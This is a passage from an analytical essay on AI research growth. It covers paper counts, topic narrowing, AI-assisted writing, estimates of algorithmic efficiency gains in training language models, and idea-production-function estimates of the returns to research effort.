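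There is some evidence of this pattern. Between 1990 and 2012, the output of established ACM authors rose from 1.4 to 1.7 papers a year, and that of the most prolific 1% of them rose from five to seven. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) reports that the average number of ICLR submissions per author rose only slightly, from 1.81 in 2021 to 1.83 in 2022. The proportion of authors with more than five submissions then rose sharply in 2023.

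Publishing pressure is unlikely to explain why deep learning grew so much faster than other fields, because researchers elsewhere also need papers for their careers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* compares computer science and its AI-related categories with two other fields, and attributes 94% to 98% of the gaps in paper growth to differences in how fast the number of authors grew.

Conferences have helped sustain the incentive to publish by accepting more papers. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) counts 412 papers at NeurIPS in 2014 and 4,036 in 2024, which is growth of 26% a year. If conferences had kept accepting the same number of papers, most newcomers could not have published there, and some might have left the field or looked for other ways to show their ability.

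Submission figures can count the same paper more than once because authors resubmit rejected papers. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and accepted 5,355, or 27.4% (ICLR, 2026). If authors resubmitted every paper until a conference accepted it, with the same chance each time, the average paper would need 1/0.274 ≈ 3.6 submissions. Under the same assumptions, a fall in the acceptance rate from 30% to 25% would eventually raise submissions by a fifth, even if the number of new papers written each year stayed the same. Counts of arXiv preprints avoid this problem because arXiv treats a revised paper as a new version of the same one.

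### Are researchers working on fewer topics?

The incentive to build on what already works may also affect what researchers study. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used a topic model to estimate the mix of subjects in each of about 110,000 AI papers on arXiv. They tracked several measures of diversity based on how many topics appear and how evenly the papers are spread among them.

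The diversity of topics in AI research grew from the late 2000s, then levelled off and began to decline in the mid-2010s, even though the number of papers was rising fast. Research became concentrated in a few topics related to deep learning. Companies studied a narrower range of topics than universities, even after accounting for differences in output and year. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, also had a narrower range than their size would suggest, and they often worked with companies.

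Klinger and colleagues draw on economic theories of why this can happen. A popular method attracts software, hardware and trained people, which makes it still more attractive. Each researcher also has reason to choose the topic with the quickest returns, even if the field would benefit from exploring more alternatives. If everyone had abandoned neural networks while they were unpopular, the method would not have been ready to benefit from better hardware.

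One objection is that concentration may be efficient. If deep learning works better than the alternatives, a field that spreads its effort evenly wastes some of it. The OECD essay acknowledges this possibility and says the evidence on whether lost diversity does harm is limited.

Measured diversity can fall without researchers abandoning any topic. Suppose a field has ten topics with 100 papers each. One common measure of diversity, the inverse of the sum of the squared shares, equals 10. If one topic then grows to 1,100 papers and the other nine grow to 200 each, the measure falls to about 5.4, although every topic has at least doubled. The result also depends on how the topics are defined, since a single deep learning topic may include very different ideas.

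Concentration matters for forecasting because similar attempts tend to succeed or fail together. A thousand small changes to one architecture are less likely to include a surprising success than a thousand varied ideas, so counting them equally overstates how much the search has expanded. The study ends in 2020, so it cannot show whether the rise of language models narrowed the field further or opened new subjects within it.

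### Papers written with AI

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave researchers a much easier way to write. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affected their output, using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences).

To find AI-assisted papers, Kusumegi and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with the originals, and looked for similar word patterns in later abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper flagged this way. They then compared each adopter's submission rate before and after that date with the rates of similar authors who had not adopted the tools.

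Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. The increase was larger for researchers who were probably writing in a second language. On arXiv, it was 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

These figures do not prove that AI caused the increase. Researchers who adopt new tools may already be entering a productive period, and someone who writes more papers has more chances to be flagged. The method also covers only abstracts and misses text that authors have edited heavily. Most importantly for deep learning, the researchers excluded core AI subjects so that rapid growth in AI research wouldn't distort the result. The effect in those subjects could be larger or smaller.

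Computer scientists seem to use AI writing tools more than other researchers do. In an analysis of 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, Liang, Manning and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of the content in computer science papers, compared with up to 9% in mathematics.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how much AI has increased the number of computer science papers. If adopters write 22% of the papers and AI has raised their output by 36.2%, then 0.362/1.362 ≈ 27% of their papers, or about 6% of all papers, would not have been written without AI. Spread over the period from late 2022 to September 2024, this adds about 0.03 to the annual logarithmic growth rate. Computer science on arXiv grew at a rate of about 0.21 between 2021 and 2025, so AI help with writing would explain around a sixth of that growth.

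The true contribution could be much higher, because the 22% refers to modified text and adopters may write more than 22% of papers. If every author had adopted AI between 2022 and 2025 and gained 36.2%, their gains would add ln 1.362 / 3 ≈ 0.10 a year, about half of the growth. Kusumegi and colleagues also expect newer models to have much larger effects than the models available before mid-2024.

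Other evidence supports the lower estimate, at least up to 2025. *Behind the Paper Explosion* finds that output per author rose only modestly between 2022 and 2025, while the number of authors continued to grow. Growth in computer science papers on arXiv also barely accelerated, from about 20% a year before 2021 to 23% afterwards. If AI had a large effect, growth from other causes must have slowed at the same time. However, AI tools may have helped some people publish who otherwise would not have, which would appear as growth in the number of authors.

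Papers that exist because writing became easier can still contain real research. If AI saves a quarter of the time a project takes, a researcher can finish a third more projects of the same quality. But AI may also make weak work easier to present well. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Polished, complex writing has therefore become a worse sign of quality, although these results do not show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

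Some AI-written papers contain little or no research. ICLR found that many submissions for 2026 cited publications that don't exist, and rejected papers after at least three people confirmed the problem. Across all types of violation, it rejected 779 submissions without full review, about 4% of the total. Obvious fabrication therefore does not explain most of the growth, though subtler problems would be harder to detect.

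arXiv has also responded, with the peer-review requirement for computer science reviews and position papers that it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). A language model can produce such papers especially cheaply because they need no new experiments. 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes arXiv's complaint that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". By July 2026, authors who submitted unchecked AI output risked a one-year suspension, and CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv was rejecting a growing share of submissions. Because of these measures, its published totals no longer reflect the full increase in what people submit.

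### Data that could separate the causes

The causes are hard to separate because technical success attracts people and money, which then produce more technical success. Records that follow individual researchers would help most, because they could show whether new authors were students or came from other fields, and whether they arrived after a breakthrough in their subject or after a new source of funding. National programmes began at different times, so researchers could also compare countries before and after each programme, with unsupported fields as a control.

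Records of the time and compute used for each paper would help to test the technical explanations. If better software made research more efficient, a paper of a given quality should take less time and compute than it used to. Papers should also take less if incentives led people to split their work, but only because each paper contains less. Telling these explanations apart would require experts to rate papers from different years without knowing when they appeared.

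The best evidence on how AI tools affect research output would come from giving randomly chosen researchers access and comparing the number and quality of their papers with those of researchers without access. ICLR already requires authors to disclose their use of language models, and linking those disclosures to authors' earlier output would be easier but less reliable. Data are also missing on how many staff companies have and how many internal research reports they produce, including those they never publish.

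## Which innovations made AI more efficient

Developers need less computing power than before to train a model of a given quality. For language models, most estimates are of a two- to tenfold reduction each year. This is what we would expect if a larger research field had produced more useful ideas, but much of the gain seems to come from a few large changes, whose benefit grew because companies kept increasing the compute they used.

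### Measuring a gain in efficiency

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the compute required to reach a given performance with the old method, divided by the compute required with the new one. For language models, performance is often measured by the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

This ratio can differ between small and large training runs, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute. If method A reaches some loss with C operations and method B reaches the same loss with C / f(C) operations, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of B over A. A method is scale-independent if f is constant, so that a twofold gain in a small test remains twofold in the largest training run, and scale-dependent if f changes with C.

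Their comparison of two architectures provides an example. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer lets each token draw directly on the earlier ones. The loss L of each falls with compute along a different curve:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

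The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Solving each equation for C gives the compute for any target:

| Target loss | Transformer | LSTM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ operations | about 7 |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ operations | about 25 |

Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 and 29. The differences probably come from rounding in the published exponents. The transformer's lead grows because its loss falls faster as compute increases. Each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

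### The early estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that training a network to AlexNet's level on ImageNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means efficiency doubled every 15 or 16 months. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found faster progress in computer vision. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, with an 80% interval from about 1.8-fold to 6-fold.

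For language models, the best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to published results and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold. That averages 2.5-fold a year, slightly less than the 2.8-fold a year implied by halving every eight months.

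The statistical uncertainty is much larger than this discrepancy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the same study's 95% interval, recalculated with updated data, as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

### Can known inventions explain a 22,000-fold gain?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the efficiency gain from individual inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and retrain it. In a small transformer, they varied the activation function, the way the model represents word order, the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, the optimizer and the learning rate schedule. Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain, and switching between common learning rate schedules made almost no difference.

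The gains also overlapped. The separate effects, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9-fold when they made all the changes together. Two methods may partly solve the same problem, such as unstable training, leaving less for the second to improve. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) separates out the changes made since the first transformers. Their individual effects multiply to 3.5-fold, but together they gave only 1.3-fold.

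Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies for inventions they had not tested: twofold for mixture of experts, up to threefold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

They suspected that some gains were larger at larger scales, so they trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers, which had older versions of four components, at a range of sizes. The retro transformer's loss fell with an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so the four newer components barely changed how quickly performance improves with compute. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067. A separate comparison of Adam with an older optimizer also found little difference in scaling.

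The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended increasing parameters in proportion to C^0.73 and data in proportion to C^0.27, where C is compute. With 100 times the compute, a developer would train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, about tenfold each in this example. Developers call this "Chinchilla scaling", after the model that demonstrated it.

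Correcting the balance makes little difference in small training runs, where the two recommendations nearly agree. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 7.3-fold at 10²³. The formula assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before they switched, but whether they did is unclear for many models.

At 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of a typical notable model's compute in 2023, the reconstruction gives the following gains over an LSTM:

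| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance of size and data | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Because gains multiply, each share is the logarithm of one gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The first share, for example, is ln 352 / ln 3,360 ≈ 72%. The two scale-dependent changes together make up 88%. Mixture of experts accounts for a factor of 2 in the remaining 2.6-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 1.3 for all the smaller changes.

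### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The main weakness of the 2023 estimate is how far it extrapolates. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude, to a scale at which nobody has trained an LSTM to check it.

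A small error in the slope therefore has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every version. Better settings for large LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers.

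A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of compute, close to the 60-fold gain in the 2024 language model study. The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore fairly well supported, but the 352-fold figure is very uncertain.

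Scale dependence also means there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year without any new invention. But it stays twice as efficient as a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

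Even that example may oversimplify mixture of experts. Forethought cites two studies that found much larger gains, sevenfold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If the studies are right, scale-dependent methods explain even more of the progress than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

Developers with small budgets benefit much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give.

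### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

Companies also have techniques that they don't publish. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much these matter, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For a model that answers a fraction y of the questions correctly, they fitted

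ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The period effect represents progress shared across the field, while the developer effect represents a company's own techniques, data and engineering. The remainder is specific to each model. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so an effect of size δ raises them as much as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/0.79).

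On this measure, progress shared across developers between the first and last periods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The periods' midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, so this was a gain of roughly 3.4-fold a year. Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

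Some of this advantage comes from the compute used to train larger models, which the study does not count. Developers often train small models on text generated by larger ones. Microsoft, for instance, relied heavily on such text to train its Phi models.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of the best models' performance. They compare Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the top scorer in their last, and estimate that compute increased nearly 5,000-fold between them. That increase adds about 2.9 in log-odds (0.79 × log₁₀ 5,000), compared with 0.7 from shared progress.

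This comparison probably overstates the role of compute. Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 came out 19 months apart, and frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which would be about 13-fold over that time. That increase would add only 0.9 in log-odds, close to the contribution of shared progress. GPT-4.5's compute is uncertain because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, and Llama 2 was not the largest model of its time. The study gives good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but its split between compute and algorithms at the frontier depends heavily on these two models.

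Better methods matter a great deal below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15%, after correction for guessing, fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025.

### Newer and faster estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

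capability = k ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta's Llama families each contain models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, so comparing models within a family gives an estimate of k. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year.

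This estimate depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold annual gain, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives a 20-fold gain. Each family contributes only four models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Despite the title, its overall estimate is a drop of about 20-fold a year. This catch-up progress affects how soon smaller developers can match a frontier model and how long a legal threshold based on training compute stays meaningful. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs.

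Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 was that training as a whole, including the stages after a model has learned to predict text, was becoming about ten times as efficient each year.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | computer vision | 2.5-fold | 1.8- to 6-fold |
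| 2024 language model study | predicting text | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | predicting text, 2012–2023, reconstructed from inventions | 2.1-fold | not given |
| Mertens and colleagues | shared progress on MMLU-Pro | 3.4-fold | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | frontier models on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| Epoch AI | all training, best guess | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
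| MIRI | catch-up on existing capabilities | 20-fold | 2- to 200-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

The higher estimates generally include more kinds of improvement. The 2024 study measures how well models predict text, while the newer ones use benchmarks and capture some of the benefit of later training. Benchmarks can also make progress look faster than it is if developers train models specifically for them.

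Another reason is that the data are sparse. One common method finds successive models with similar performance and measures how fast their training compute falls. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. The gap arose because one company trained its model more efficiently than another, so it gives almost no information about the annual trend.

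Statistical models don't rely on such pairs, but they can't easily separate the effects of algorithms and compute because both improved at the same time. Selection can also bias their estimates. For example, if small models enter the data only when they are unusually efficient, extra compute will look less useful than it is, and the statistical model will overestimate the contribution of algorithms. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of such biases, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study's estimate.

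Tenfold annual progress also seems high given how little models have changed. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that the visible differences in architecture can explain a gain that large, and suggests that better data and scale-dependent methods are the likely sources. The evidence is consistent with gains of several-fold a year, but is too weak to choose between, say, threefold and tenfold.

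### The falling price of a benchmark score

By most estimates, the cost of using AI has fallen faster than the compute needed to train it to a given level of performance. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with a newly released OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

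Prices fall fastest for new capabilities. In the first quarter after a model reaches a new level, the price of that level drops by 66%, but two years later it is falling by only 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until competitors catch up. They say the decline goes back five years, but the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), measures it directly only since 2023.

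Such prices are a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency in training because they also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. A developer can also lower the price by spending more on training, since a small model trained for longer can replace a larger one that costs more to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Hans Gundlach, finds that prices for a fixed performance fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about threefold a year to algorithms, after restricting the data to open models to limit the effect of competition and removing the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this is close to the 2024 study's estimate and to the fourfold that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025.

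### Why counting methods says little about progress

If a few changes and growing compute account for most of the gain, the number of new methods is a weak guide to progress. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the smaller changes to the transformer together improved efficiency 1.3-fold. Twice as many changes of the same quality would have increased the total gain by at most another factor of 1.3. Ten times more compute would have widened the modern transformer's lead over an LSTM by a factor of 2.4. At the historical growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 20 months.

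Counting only adopted methods does not solve the problem, because the transformer would still count only once.

The size of a gain is also hard to judge when a paper comes out. Most researchers can afford only small experiments, where a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unremarkable or even harmful. Other methods help less in larger models, as the new optimizers did. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Progress may therefore depend more on how many groups can run large experiments than on how many ideas they have.

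Forecasters therefore risk counting the same cause twice. A model that adds a steady rate of algorithmic progress to a separate trend in compute would keep predicting efficiency gains even if compute stopped growing. If most past gains depended on scale, further gains would slow down too. However, Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before its 2026 analysis without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can.

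### What these accounts may miss

Compute might not have grown without small improvements, which weakens the case against them. Some barely affect efficiency but make training more stable, and a run on thousands of chips is useless if it fails halfway. Others, such as FlashAttention, save time and memory without reducing the number of operations, so a compute-equivalent gain does not measure their benefit. If methods like these made larger training runs possible, part of the benefit that the reconstruction attributes to scale is due to them.

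Better data may also matter more than the reconstruction suggests. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), while acknowledging that new architectures, optimizers and reinforcement learning have recently begun to contribute more. Developers once trained models on lightly filtered web pages, but now they select and rewrite text for the tasks they want models to perform, and often generate it with other models.

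In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

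These gains also overlap. Multiplied together, they come to 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. They warn that careful data selection probably helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. Forethought cites research suggesting that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that data mattered more than model design in small training runs, but weaker evidence about the frontier.

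Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can bring even larger gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires an existing stronger model, so it helps other developers catch up more than it helps the leader move ahead.

The largest omission is post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The first reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they gained as much on some benchmarks as a tenfold increase in training compute would have given, though they also cost more to run. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

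Post-training gains may depend on scale too. Reinforcement learning works only if a model sometimes succeeds at a task, and Forethought points to studies in which small models' performance levels off far below that of larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's compute-equivalent gain changes with scale, but no study has yet done the same for reinforcement learning.

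## What each doubling of research effort buys

AI training becomes several times more efficient each year, but the research behind it is growing fast too. To predict what would happen if research sped up or slowed down, a forecaster needs to know how much efficiency each increase in effort produces. Economists study this in other industries with a formula called the idea production function. For AI, the formula can give answers from below 1 to as high as 11, depending mainly on what the forecaster counts as research effort. The answer also helps determine whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress by themselves.

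### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard version in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software, where it reads

(dA/dt) / A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is efficiency, so the left side is its growth rate. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ = 0.5, perhaps because some researchers pursue the same ideas.

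The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency improves. If β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can achieve. Such a group might take one year to double efficiency, two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that, so steady exponential progress requires ever more research.

The returns to research follow from the case of steady growth. If efficiency grows at a constant rate g_A, the right side of the formula must also stay constant. Growing effort raises it at a rate of λ × g_I, where g_I is the growth rate of effort, while harder ideas lower it at a rate of β × g_A. These must cancel out, so

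r = λ / β = g_A / g_I

The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. For example, if efficiency quadruples when cumulative effort doubles, r is 2.

This division gives only the ratio of λ to β, although their separate values matter if effort changes suddenly. Returns of 1 could mean that both exponents are 1 or that both are 0.3. A sudden tenfold increase in effort would at first make progress ten times faster in the first case, but only twice as fast in the second.

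### Moore's law and ideas becoming harder to find

The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied the research behind Moore's law. They divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired.

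Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

Even so, the returns to chip research were high. Effort grew at 6.8% a year, so r = 0.35 / 0.068 ≈ 5, compared with about 0.3 for the whole US economy. Output per researcher fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so much, not because ideas were running out unusually fast.

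Some of the dispute over this work concerns the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal rate of progress. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a more than 30-million-fold increase, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The distinction matters little for forecasting AI because the trends in question are exponential.

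Deciding whose research to count is a more serious problem. When Bloom and colleagues counted only spending likely to be on semiconductors, research effort grew 8-fold instead of 18-fold. When they counted only Intel and its competitor AMD, it grew 352-fold. Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth is a poor guide to the industry's. Across these measures, the returns range from about 7 down to 2.6. Output per researcher falls on every measure, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

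It is also hard to show that research effort caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues re-examined the data on the US economy and found that the number of researchers and productivity had risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, 66 years of data were only as informative as about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not rule out that this measure of effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). AI forecasters face the same problem because papers, staff, computing power and efficiency have all risen together.

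*Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) summarises a further objection from the writer Alexey Guzey, that a few industries cannot establish a global trend and that economists have no reliable measure of innovation. Bloom and colleagues needed industries with good data on both research and results, and such industries may not be typical. Their evidence is stronger for the technologies they studied than for research in general.

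### How the measure of effort changes the answer

The same difficulty is much larger in AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold. Half the weight goes to an estimate of how quickly the compute for running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen, and the rest to three estimates of training efficiency. Dividing 0.92 by different measures of research effort gives very different returns:

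| Measure of research effort | Logarithmic growth per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and experiment compute at leading AI companies | 1.15 | 0.8 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Machine learning papers on arXiv | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| AI publications in OpenAlex | 0.08 | 11 |

With returns of 1.07, a doubling of cumulative effort roughly doubles efficiency. With returns of 11, it multiplies efficiency by about 2,000.

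A forecaster who always uses the same measure of research effort may not notice the problem. If OpenAlex publications keep growing at 0.08 a year, returns of 11 correctly reproduce efficiency growth of about 0.9. But returns estimated from papers apply only to changes in papers, so it is an error to apply them to another kind of effort, such as a doubling of staff at OpenAI or the arrival of AI researchers.

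The figures for efficiency growth and staff growth must also cover the same years. Suppose company staff grew at 0.4 a year during the 2010s and at 0.86 after ChatGPT came out. Dividing efficiency growth in the 2010s by the later rate would understate that decade's returns by about half. Tadepalli acknowledges such a mismatch. The staff growth figure mostly covers the period since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the other estimates go back to 2012.

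The research counted must also concern the same subject as the efficiency gains. The OpenAlex count includes work on logic and knowledge-based systems, which probably does little to make language models more efficient. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues used a closer match, counting only authors whose papers OpenAlex linked to both computer vision and deep learning. Their figures imply that this group grew at about 0.64 a year, much faster than either publication count. Dividing the growth in vision efficiency by this rate gives returns of 1.45. Narrow measures have their own bias in a new field, because a group that starts very small can grow extremely fast.

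The estimated returns also depend on the choice of efficiency measure. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines includes only improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale, which amount to 0.09 a year. Using only that estimate, with company staff as the measure of research effort, would give returns of about 0.1.

### Why papers are a poor measure of effort

Papers are a product of research, so counting them does not directly measure the effort behind them. Erdil and colleagues point out the same weakness in patents, which economists have used to measure both effort and results. Paper counts also rise when researchers split a project into several papers, and they leave out the unpublished work of the companies that build most leading models.

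In medicine, estimates of research productivity depend heavily on how research effort is measured. Bloom and colleagues compared the number of medical publications with the years of life saved by falling death rates. Between 1975 and 2006, the yearly number of cancer publications grew 3.5-fold, while the number reporting clinical trials grew 14-fold. Using the same death rates throughout, they found that research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 if they counted all publications, but by 4.8 if they counted only trials. When they allowed for duplicated effort (λ = 0.75), productivity per publication rose slightly.

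Headcount is a better measure of research effort at the leading companies than the number of papers. But it includes sales and support staff, and it counts an experienced researcher the same as a new recruit. It also leaves out the computers that researchers use to test their ideas.

### Published estimates

Most published estimates for software lie between 0.8 and 4. The chess estimate uses the best data, because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, have recorded its progress in detail. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing time. They measured effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes, so they estimated the returns to experiments more than to programmers.

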